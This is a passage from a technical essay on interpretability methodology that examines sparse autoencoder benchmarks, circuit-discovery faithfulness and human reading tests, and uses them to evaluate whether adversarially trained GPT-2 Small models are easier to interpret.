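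The test also covers only which words matter, not which replacements the gradient favors. To test that, the experimenter could show readers two possible replacements for a word and ask which would make a given next word more likely. The map would show the gradient's estimate of each replacement's effect, and the experimenter would again run the model to find the answer.

Detecting a ten-point advantage with 80% power takes about 750 independent judgements in each of the four conditions, and more if the same people judge many passages. Extra readers cannot make up for having only one robust model, so the experimenter should divide the judgements among several training runs.

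## Scoring features with sparse autoencoders

To find out whether the features inside a robust model are easier to separate or label, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and score the result. This takes little compute and no human readers. But untrained models can also score well, small differences are often noise, and one model may have a lower reconstruction error than another for reasons unrelated to its features.

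### How a sparse autoencoder learns

For each token's activations $x$, the autoencoder calculates a strength $z_i$ for every direction $d_i$ in its dictionary and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b), \qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ to minimise:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

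The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of directions for every token and rebuild the activations almost perfectly without separating anything.

Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero strengths. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero. Elimadi used BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch, so one token can use 50 directions and another 14 as long as the batch average is 32.

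A limit is safer than a penalty for comparing two models. If one model's activations are twice as large, the squared error is four times as large but the penalty only doubles, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. That model's autoencoder would then use more directions and leave a smaller share of the activations unexplained, even though both autoencoders had the same settings.

### What the scores measure

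Researchers calculate reconstruction error on text that the autoencoder has not seen. They must hold the dictionary size and the number of active directions constant, because increasing either normally lowers the error. For a related score, they feed $\hat x$ back into the language model in place of $x$ and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

Other scores evaluate the directions themselves. Many of them belong to SAEBench, a widely used set of tests that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits. In a probing test, a simple classifier predicts a property of a text, such as its language, from the strengths of only a few directions. High accuracy suggests that those directions represent the property. The original SAEBench version uses five datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113.

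Automated labelling uses two language models, or one model in two roles. The first is given texts that strongly activate a direction and writes a label for it. The second uses the label to predict which other texts activate the direction. The score is the agreement between these predictions and the real activations, usually averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen directions.

Intervention scores measure the effect of switching directions off. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with classifiers that recognise different professions in biographies. It switches off the directions that matter most to one classifier and checks whether the others still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. It switches off the directions most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears.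 RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing another, such as the language spoken there.

### Random models can score like trained ones

A useful score should be higher for a trained language model than for one with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

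- the original weights from before any training
- new random weights throughout, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place

They also included a control that kept the trained model's other weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens at several layers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, and 32 could be active on each token. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 random directions per autoencoder. To test a label, the model used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activated the direction.

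In Pythia-6.9B, the label scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random models' reconstruction scores were also broadly closer to each other than to the control's. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained the autoencoders on a billion tokens, which they tried for two model sizes. The problem is less severe in small models, where random versions had lower label scores than trained ones. GPT-2 Small is close to those models in size, but that alone does not guarantee that the scores will distinguish a trained model from a random one.

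Features from a model with random weights can score well because random weights don't erase the identity of the token. If "small" always has the same embedding, it still produces a recognisable pattern after passing through random layers. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, the strongest activations of a direction in layer 12 were all on the word "small". Such a direction is easy to label, but we can't use it to find out what the network has learned.

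Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained and random models by measuring the entropy of each direction's activation across tokens, which is low if the direction responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained model had directions that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels.

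In the random models, directions that responded to fewer tokens had higher label scores. This effect could also occur in a robust model, even though it has been trained. If adversarial training replaces features for topics with features for single words, as Chen and colleagues' results on images suggest it might, label scores could rise because the features have become simpler. Experimenters should therefore report token entropy alongside label scores.

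Instead of damaging the language model, Chanin shuffled the dictionary of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, so that each strength went with the wrong direction. The label score stayed at 0.790, and accuracy on the original probing test fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. Both scores depend only on the strengths $z_i$, so they cannot detect errors in the directions $d_i$. But the RAVEL score, which measures whether one fact can be changed without affecting another, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

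An autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to use the same number of directions, scored 0.694 for labels and 0.744 for probing. A label score of 0.7 may therefore be close to what an experimenter would get without learning a dictionary.

### How large a difference must be

Chanin audited six SAEBench tests in three ways. He first measured noise by running each test five times, with different random seeds, on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Automated labels scored 0.839 on average, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. If an experimenter scores two autoencoders once each, the smallest difference that counts as reliable at the 95% level is:

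$$|\Delta|^*=t\,s\sqrt2\approx 2.78\times0.004\times1.41\approx 0.016$$

The multiplier $t$ is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The second autoencoder's score of 0.850 is not reliably better than the first's 0.839.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $n$ runs per autoencoder, Chanin's formula is $t\,s\sqrt{2/n}$, where $t$ depends on $n$. For three runs this gives about $2.3s$, or 0.009 for automated labels. The paper gives $1.6s$, which does not follow from the formula.

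The table shows the single-run rule applied to several scores. The thresholds for GPT-2 Small use the standard deviations that Chanin measured on an autoencoder for the model's sixth layer.

| Score | Threshold, Gemma 2 2B | Threshold, GPT-2 Small | Average score, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 113 datasets, five directions | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.724 |
| Probing with five datasets, one direction | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.700 |
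| Automated labels | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.868 |
| TPP, 50 directions switched off | 0.083 | 0.024 | 0.088 |
| SCR, ten directions switched off | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.128 |
| SCR, 500 directions switched off | 0.086 | 0.236 | 0.222 |

On GPT-2 Small, the threshold for the last score is larger than the score. All these thresholds are also too low for comparing a standard and a robust model, because they account only for noise in the scoring. Retraining the autoencoder or the language model with another seed adds more noise.

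Chanin's next test used data with known features. SynthSAEBench generates artificial activations from 16,384 feature directions, some of which can be active only when a more general "parent" feature is active. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 directions each and measured how well the learned directions matched the true ones. He then checked whether the benchmark scores ranked the autoencoders in the same order as these measurements did.

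Probing did fairly well. With 16 directions, its rank correlation with the true match was between 0.49 and 0.87 for properties based on features that the autoencoders had room to learn. But its accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every autoencoder, so those scores could hardly distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. With ten directions switched off, TPP had almost no correlation with the true match (−0.03), while SCR had a correlation of 0.65. With 500 switched off, SCR's correlation was −0.64. Even with ten, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Automated labels and RAVEL need real language, so this test cannot validate them.

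In the remaining test, Chanin trained four autoencoders of different kinds on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and tracked their scores during training. Their reconstructions improved, but TPP with 50 or more directions got worse for all four, and SCR with ten directions got worse for two. He recommends avoiding both scores.

He then trained four similar variants of one design, with three seeds each, to test whether the scores could distinguish them. For most scores, differences between seeds and between checkpoints obscured the differences between variants. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants reliably: four measures of reconstruction or dictionary use, sae-probes with one or five directions, and one of the RAVEL scores. Scores based on automated labels did not separate them reliably. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma 2 2B, so a study of GPT-2 Small can use only the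 reconstruction, dictionary-use and probing scores from this group.

This was a demanding test because the variants were so similar, and a strongly robust model might differ more from a standard one. When the autoencoders were very different, the rankings from different scores agreed more closely (average rank correlation 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants). But in both comparisons, the autoencoders were trained on the same language model. Reconstruction error is the most stable score in that setting, but the most likely to mislead when the language models differ.

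### Each model needs its own dictionary

An autoencoder trained on the standard model may fit the robust model poorly simply because the activations have changed. Experimenters therefore train a separate autoencoder on each model. They might then list the features that only one of the autoencoders has learned, for example to test the prediction that robust models drop features that an attack can erase.

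Sparse autoencoders learn different dictionaries even when trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched directions between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. They counted a direction as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder (what activates it) and by decoder (what it adds to the reconstruction), with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

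On a layer of Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 directions each shared only 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 directions each shared 30%. Training more autoencoders added matches slowly. Among nine autoencoders trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average autoencoder's directions still had no match in any of the other eight.

The labels of the unmatched directions scored lower on average, but many were accurate, so a single autoencoder probably misses features that a person could understand. If a feature seems to be missing from a robust model, the model may still have it, and the autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

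Larger dictionaries and more active directions reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the older penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, so the TopK limit makes activation scale easier to handle but also makes dictionaries less stable.

The overlap between autoencoders trained on different models should be compared with the overlap between autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds. Suppose two autoencoders share 42% of their directions when both are trained on the standard model, 44% when both are trained on the robust model, and 41% when one is trained on each. Adversarial training has then changed the dictionary little more than a new seed would. If the overlap between models were 20% instead, the models would probably represent different features, or the same features in different directions. The comparison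 works best when both models come from the same checkpoint, as in Elimadi's experiment, because their neurons start with the same roles.

The autoencoders in the cross-model comparison should also be trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study found similar dictionaries in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 partly because every autoencoder started from the same seed.

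### Lower error without clearer features

Activation scale is the simplest reason why error can differ between models. If every activation in a layer shrinks by 10% and the next layer compensates, the squared error falls by 19% and the features stay the same. The effect can go the other way as well: Elimadi's robust model had 2.65% less error than the standard one in the original units but about 12% less after normalisation. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations removes this problem:

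$$E=\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average activation vector, and both sums run over the same tokens. $E$ is the share of the variance that the autoencoder does not explain. It depends on how the variance is distributed across dimensions, but not on scale.

To see why, suppose a layer has only two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn independently from normal distributions centred on zero. This layer has no features to find. The autoencoder has four directions, one for positive and one for negative values of each activation, and can use only one per token. It does best by reconstructing whichever activation is larger in absolute value, so its error is the square of the other.

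If both numbers have a variance of 1, the average error is:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(x_1^2,\,x_2^2)\big]=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\approx0.36$$

The total variance is 2, so $E$ is 18%. If the variances are instead 1.8 and 0.2, the total is still 2, but the second number is usually small, so ignoring it adds little error. The average error falls to about 0.15, and $E$ falls to 7%. The error more than halves even though the total variance, the dictionary and the number of active directions stay the same, and both sets of activations are pure noise.

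The same can happen on the scale of GPT-2 Small. Researchers can rotate the 768 dimensions so that they are uncorrelated and rank them by variance. Suppose the variance of dimension $j$ in this ranking falls as a power of $j$:

$$\lambda_j\propto j^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the top 32 dimensions hold 56% of the variance, and with $\alpha=1.2$ they hold 73%. An autoencoder that uses 32 directions per token could learn those dimensions, with one direction for each sign, without separating any features. It would leave 44% of the variance unexplained in the first case and 27% in the second.

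This weakens the inference that Gorton and Lewis drew from ResNet18, where the activations of more robust models were easier to reconstruct. They reasoned that superposition gives an autoencoder more features to learn, more active features per input and more interference to separate, so a lower error should mean less superposition. Superposition may plausibly raise the error in these ways, but a lower error can also have other causes. Gorton and Lewis standardised each model's activations separately, which removes differences in scale but not correlations between neurons. Strong correlations also concentrate the variance in fewer dimensions, which can make activations easier to reconstruct.

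Concentration could even accompany more superposition, because a robust model that kept all its features but represented them in fewer dimensions would have more overlap between them. In the toy model, the squared overlaps between 100 features total at least 400 in 20 dimensions and at least 900 in 10.

Gorton and Lewis may still be right that concentration comes from losing features, but reconstruction error alone is not enough to tell whether they are.

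### Is spectrum decay independent evidence?

Elimadi supplemented the autoencoder results with α-ReQ, an estimate of the exponent $\alpha$ above that does not require an autoencoder. α-ReQ generally rose as the GPT-2 models became more robust, and Elimadi concludes from this that the autoencoder results are not an artefact of the autoencoders.

The α-ReQ result makes it unlikely that the trend came only from a quirk of autoencoder training, since the activations themselves changed. But a higher $\alpha$ means that the variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions, which is what lowered the error in the examples with no features. The result is therefore not independent evidence of less superposition. It makes the alternative explanation more likely, because it suggests that the robust models have more concentrated activations.

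Spectrum decay cannot measure superposition by itself because it is calculated from the covariance matrix, which contains the variances of the activations and the relationships between pairs of them. Bereska and colleagues point out that this matrix cannot reveal more dimensions than there are neurons, whereas superposition means having more features than neurons. They encountered this limit when they tried to use a similar matrix to identify features that always occur together.

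For example, one model might represent two features at right angles in two dimensions, and another might represent 100 features in directions spaced evenly around a circle. If the features within each model are independent and equally variable, both models spread their variance equally over the two dimensions. The decay is therefore zero in both, although the first has one feature per dimension and the second has 50. Elimadi also reports the participation ratio, which counts how many dimensions carry substantial variance and has the same limitation.

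### Making the scores comparable

Variance-normalised error should replace raw error as the main reconstruction score. To account for concentration as well, an experimenter can train another autoencoder for each model on artificial noise. The noise should follow a multivariate bell curve with the same mean and covariance matrix as that model's activations, so that it has the same spectrum but no sparse features. The useful quantity is how much better the autoencoder does on the real activations:

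$$Q=1-\frac{E_{\text{real}}}{E_{\text{noise}}}$$

In the two-number example, $Q$ is zero for both sets of activations because they are already noise of this kind. If a robust model has lower error than the standard one but the same $Q$, concentration probably explains the improvement. If the robust model's $Q$ is higher, its activations contain more sparse structure than their spectrum accounts for. Heap and colleagues made a simpler version of this comparison for word vectors, using noise with the same mean and variance.

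A higher $Q$ would not show that the model had learned the extra structure, since random networks can also produce activations that are easy to decompose. The experimenter should therefore randomise the weights of both models, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix, and score the results. For any score $M$, the comparison becomes:

$$D=(M_{\text{robust}}-M_{\text{robust, random}})-(M_{\text{standard}}-M_{\text{standard, random}})$$

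If the random version of the robust model still has the advantage, the advantage comes from the size of the weights rather than from what they compute. Repeating the comparison with the trained embeddings left in place is also useful, because an advantage that appears only then would come from the embeddings, which adversarial training on shifted embeddings is especially likely to change.

Probing needs a different baseline, because a robust model may have lost information about some properties. A classifier that uses all 768 activations can test whether the information is present. Suppose this classifier scores 90% on both models, but one that uses only five autoencoder directions scores 80% on the standard model and 86% on the robust one. The information is then easier to isolate in the robust model. If the full classifier also scores higher on the robust model, part of the gain may come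 from that model representing the property better.

Every score should come from several autoencoders per model, with at least three seeds and three dictionary sizes. For GPT-2 Small, the dictionaries could have 3,072, 12,288 and 49,152 directions, and each autoencoder would cost less than a dollar to train at the prices assumed earlier. Dictionary size matters because a large dictionary may split one general feature into several specific ones. In Bereska and colleagues' tests on a small artificial task, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. If the robust model is easier to decompose at only one size, the result may reflect how well that size suits each model. Extra autoencoders, like extra human readers, cannot make up for having only one robust model.

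An experimenter could test these corrections on data with known features before applying them to a language model. A generator like SynthSAEBench could produce four sets of activations, one for each combination of low or high overlap between features and an even or concentrated spectrum. A good measure of superposition should change with the overlap but not with the spectrum. Raw error will probably change with both. If $Q$ does too, a higher $Q$ in a robust language model would not be enough to show that its features overlap less.

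## Measuring circuits and testing human readers

Autoencoder scores describe a model's activations. They don't measure how much of the network someone has to read to explain a behaviour, or whether that person could then predict what the model will do. Researchers use circuit size to estimate how much has to be read, and they can test prediction directly by asking people what the model will do.

### Faithfulness

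Most circuit studies of GPT-2 Small use the indirect object task, which includes the "Anna and Tom" prompts. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Let $Y$ be the lead of the right name, meaning the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If only a circuit of $k$ connections stays intact and the rest carry their values from a corrupted prompt, its faithfulness is:

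$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

Suppose the lead is 4 on the original prompt. Elimadi corrupted prompts by swapping the two names, which makes "John" the right answer and changes the lead to about −4. A circuit with a lead of 2.8 then has a faithfulness of $(2.8+4)/(4+4)=0.85$.

The faithfulness score depends on the corrupted prompt. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which made "Mary" and "John" about equally likely and so brought the lead close to zero. With that prompt, a circuit with the same lead of 2.8 would have a faithfulness of only 0.70. With swapped names, even a circuit that does not distinguish the names scores 0.5. Two circuits reported as 85% faithful in different papers may therefore reproduce very different amounts of the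 behaviour.

### How the search works

The exact way to measure a connection's importance is to corrupt it alone and run the model again. Doing this for all 32,491 connections takes many runs, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. Elimadi used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original and corrupted prompts and record each component's output, $z_u$ and $z'_u$.
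2. Mix the embeddings of the two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, in $m$ different proportions. Both papers used five.
3. Run the model on each mixture, calculate the gradient of the loss $L=-Y$ at the input of each component $v$, and average the gradients.
4. Multiply the change in $u$'s output by this average, which estimates how much corrupting the connection from $u$ to $v$ would raise the loss:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(x'+\tfrac{j}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

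5. Average the scores over many prompts, keep the $k$ connections with the largest absolute scores and measure $F(k)$.

The mixtures help detect connections whose gradient is zero on the original prompt. Suppose a connection carries the value 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss stays flat until the value drops below 0.5, then rises by 4 per unit, so corrupting the connection raises the loss by 2. The gradient at 1 is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would discard the connection. Across the five mixtures, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient averages −1.6, which gives an estimated effect of 1.6.

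EAP-IG is less reliable on the indirect object task than on most others. When Hanna and colleagues scored connections by their effect on the lead, circuits based on exact interventions soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, but EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6.

### One model has many circuits

Comparing circuit sizes requires a faithfulness threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which model has the smaller circuit, as it did in Elimadi's experiment. Tigges and colleagues required 80% faithfulness, and Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85%. Tigges and colleagues found the circuit size by binary search, which works only if adding connections never lowers faithfulness. Sometimes it does, as when the faithfulness of one of Elimadi's Greater-Than circuits fell from 0.94 to 0.87 as the circuit grew from 2,000 to 4,000 connections. It is safer to publish the full curve of faithfulness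 against circuit size and to name the main threshold before looking at the results.

Whatever the threshold, the search finds a small circuit, but not necessarily the smallest. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the indirect object task with every other connection set to zero. They penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, although they shared only 96 connections.

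They also found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. Accuracy is a looser standard than faithfulness, and a circuit this small may be using a shortcut. For example, an attention head that lowers the score of every name it reads would penalise "John" twice and "Mary" once, without representing who gave what to whom. But if the same model can have one circuit of three connections and another of more than a thousand for the same task, a twofold difference in circuit size between two models may reflect the search more than the models.

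The choice of prompts also adds noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts and reran the circuit search each time. On average, two circuits for the same model and task shared 56% of their combined connections. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For comparing robust and standard models, the variation in circuit size matters more than the overlap, and the same resampling would measure it.

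Differences between prompt templates can also affect the measured size of a circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups, depending on the template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A circuit found on mixed prompts may therefore combine several smaller ones. If adversarial training led a model to handle all templates the same way, its combined circuit would shrink even if the circuit for each template stayed the same size. An experimenter can check whether the individual circuits also shrank by searching for a circuit on each template separately.

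### When other components compensate

Removing a component can change what the others do. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that stay mostly inactive until someone removes the main ones. Researchers call this self-repair. According to Elimadi's literature review, one cause is layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activations, so removing one contribution increases the effect of the others.

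Self-repair hides important components from any method that tests them one at a time. If head A supplies the whole lead and head B would supply it if A were removed, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed the connections of their three-connection circuit from the full model. The model was still right at least 99.8% of the time with any one connection removed, but only about 31% with any two removed.

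Adversarial training could encourage backup routes, because an attack that disables one route does less damage if another is available. A robust model might then be harder to understand even if its circuit is small, since the circuit would leave out the backups. An experimenter can find them by removing the strongest component, scoring the remaining ones again and repeating. Elimadi ran this kind of test on whole components, but not on individual connections.

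Another common test removes the entire circuit and checks whether the rest of the model can still do the task. If it can't, that doesn't prove the circuit contained everything important. When Chen and colleagues removed their 1,158-connection circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, close to guessing. But 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place, and that circuit works perfectly on its own.

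### Unequal denominators

Faithfulness divides by the model's own effect, so the same shortfall lowers the score more when that effect is smaller. Suppose a circuit's lead is 0.4 too low. Faithfulness is 0.95 if the model's lead differs by 8 between the original and corrupted prompts, but 0.80 if it differs by 2. Wu and colleagues traced the most extreme scores on individual prompts to small denominators rather than bad circuits.

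A robust model with smaller margins could therefore need a larger circuit to reach the same threshold, making it harder to show that robust circuits are smaller. But if adversarial training scales down all the output scores together, the shortfall shrinks too and the ratio stays the same. Reporting the shortfall in logits alongside $F(k)$ would distinguish the two cases. Averaging the leads over all prompts before dividing keeps a few prompts with tiny denominators from dominating the result.

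### Does a smoother model only look simpler?

The most serious problem for this comparison is that the search may work better on the robust model. EAP-IG relies on gradients, which predict the effect of a large change well only if the loss is nearly linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that correcting for curvature removed roughly 78% to 90% of the error in a simpler gradient method, on GPT-2 and two other models. As with gradient heat maps, adversarial training may make EAP-IG's scores more accurate by reducing curvature, without changing the mechanism.

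Suppose both models have a circuit of 500 connections that is 95% faithful. In the robust model, the search ranks all 500 among its top 1,000. In the standard model, it ranks 450 of them near the top but places the last few around rank 8,000, because their gradients are misleading. The standard model's circuit will appear eight times as large as the robust model's. Its faithfulness curve will rise quickly and then stay almost flat for thousands of connections, which is the shape Elimadi found for the standard model.

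It is unclear how strong this bias is. The attack's shifts are usually much shorter than the distance between the embeddings of two names. The loss may be smooth near each prompt but still curve sharply between the original and the corrupted one. Direct interventions can settle this in four steps:

- **Check the scores.** In each model, corrupt 500 connections one at a time, half of them from the top 2,000 and half from the rest. If the gradient scores match the measured effects better in the robust model, the search had an advantage there.
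- **Look for missed connections.** *AtP* (2024) proposes corrupting random groups of low-scoring components together. A large effect means that the search overlooked something in the group.
- **Exchange the circuits.** Models trained from the same checkpoint have the same connections, so an experimenter can test the robust model's circuit inside the standard model. If it is just as faithful there, the standard model had a small circuit all along and the search missed it.
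- **Repeat the search with exact effects.** Corrupting every connection on 200 prompts takes about 6.5 million forward passes. With 20 tokens per prompt, this would cost about 10 cents at the prices assumed earlier, or 5 dollars if the code ran 50 times slower.

Measuring exact effects takes so little compute for a model as small as GPT-2 that there is little reason to rely on gradients. However, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that accurate scores for individual connections don't guarantee that the connections work together as a circuit. An experimenter should therefore also try a method that optimises the whole set of connections at once, like the one Chen and colleagues used. If the robust model's circuit is still smaller, the smoothness of its gradients is unlikely to explain the difference.

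### Can people predict what a unit does?

A smaller circuit should be easier to follow, at least up to a point. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 1,000 participants predicted the outputs of simple models less accurately as the number of operations increased. But nobody can follow a thousand connections step by step, so cutting a circuit from 4,000 connections to 1,000 may not help a reader at all. An experiment with people is needed to find out.

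The closest such experiment, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared image networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The researchers picked 84 random units from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. They chose these numbers by calculating how many units they would need to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

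Participants who saw synthetic reference images, made by following the gradient that raises the unit's activation, did significantly better on the robust network than on the standard one. Among participants who saw real photographs instead, most differences between the nine models were not significant. Real photographs also helped more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

Adversarial training improved the pictures that researchers could generate from a unit, but there is little sign that it made the unit's response to real images more predictable. This is discouraging for language models, because text optimised to activate a feature is usually gibberish, so readers have to rely on real examples. But the study tested only single units, so it would have missed an improvement in features spread across several units.

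The test was also easy, because one photograph was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other was among the least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the non-robust models, accuracy dropped sharply. A person can recognise the images that activate a unit most without knowing how the unit responds to ordinary images.

In a harder version of the test, people predict how changing an input will affect a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked participants which of two squares in a photograph would change a unit's activation more if covered. Synthetic images helped participants no more than simpler aids did. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a similar test with 191 participants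 and three networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the vision transformer, the closest of the three to a language model, was significantly harder to predict than the other two. For text, experimenters could adapt the word-replacement test used for heat maps.

### Readers and model judges for text

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a language model about the size of GPT-2 Small. A judge sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature at similar strength, and has to pick out the fifth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 features themselves and were right 65% of the time, or 78% when the feature was most active.

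Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. It usually scored lower than the humans, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people cannot see. Model judges are cheap enough to test thousands of features. But even with a high correlation across features, a judge could be biased towards one language model's features, so people should check a sample of features from both the robust and the standard model.

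Judges can also score well by exploiting how the test is built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, in which a model had to decide whether marked words fitted a feature's label. Most of the positive examples placed the strongest activation exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the models that read the labels. Chen recommends cutting texts at random positions and repeating the test with labels from other features. One model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it saw the right labels and at 0.013 with the wrong ones.

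Texts that should not activate the feature also need checking. In a test on a protein model, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the feature was active in 5.8% of the examples meant to be the odd one out. This happened mostly with features that are often active. If a robust model has more of these features, its score could drop simply because more of its questions have no right answer.

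### What a fair reading test needs

An experimenter could compare a robust and a standard language model by showing readers eight texts that activate a feature, then asking which of two new texts also activates it. Asking readers to predict activations is better than asking them to rate explanations, because people tend to prefer explanations that look tidy, as they did with the sparse heat maps in the CLIP study. Readers who answer without seeing the eight texts would provide a baseline, as in the explanation score that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.

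Neither the readers nor the people preparing the questions should know which model a feature comes from, and each session should mix features from both models. The new texts should cover the whole range of activation strengths. Some of the texts that don't activate the feature should contain the word that most often activates it. Otherwise, readers could do well by matching words, which would favour a model with simpler features.

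The experimenter should match the features on how often they are active, because frequency can affect how hard the questions are. But adversarial training may change how often features are active, and matching would then remove part of its effect. The experimenter should therefore also test a random sample of features.

Each participant in the ResNet-50 study received $2.79, which comes to about $176 for the 63 people who judged one model with one type of reference image. If reading takes three times as long as looking at pictures, the same number of judgements would cost about $530 per language model.

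Readers can test circuits in the same way. One group would study a labelled diagram of the robust model's circuit, another would study one of the standard model's circuit, and a third would see only examples of the task. All three groups would predict how strongly each model favors one name over another on new prompts, including some with a third name or an unfamiliar template. If the smaller circuit's diagram does not improve predictions more than the larger one's, the difference in size has no practical value to a reader.

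## The GPT-2 Small experiment, examined step by step

Elimadi, an independent researcher, ended an August 2026 paper on toy models by asking whether less superposition makes real robust models easier to interpret. The GPT-2 Small experiment followed in September. To Elimadi's knowledge, it is the first controlled test of whether a model with simpler representations also has smaller circuits. It used adversarial training mainly to produce the simpler representations. The experiment therefore covers the claims about easier decomposition and smaller circuits, but not those about readable gradients and easier labelling.

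### Seven models and two gates

All seven models continued training from OpenAI's released checkpoint on the same billion tokens of OpenWebText. One trained without attacks. The other six trained with ten-step attacks on their embeddings, each using a different combination of the three radii and two weights in the dose series.

Each robust model then had to keep its accuracy on the indirect object task and pass the check for gradient masking. All six kept their accuracy, and four also passed the gradient masking check. For the main comparison, Elimadi used the standard model and the most robust model, which was trained with a radius of 10% and a weight of 0.5 on the attacked text.

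The experiment used separate parts of the text collection for training the models, testing their robustness, training the autoencoders and evaluating them. This is good practice because it keeps text that a model or an autoencoder has already seen from inflating the scores.

### Robustness and what it cost

The main robust model's susceptibility was 0.362 nats, compared with 1.642 for the standard model, and both models kept their accuracy on names above 99%.

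Adversarial training reduced performance on the Greater-Than task. OpenAI's checkpoint scored 0.706, the standard model 0.671 and the robust model 0.442. Ordinary further training therefore lowered the score by 0.035, and adding the attacks lowered it by another 0.229. The first gate did not detect this loss because it tests only accuracy on names.

### Fewer active features

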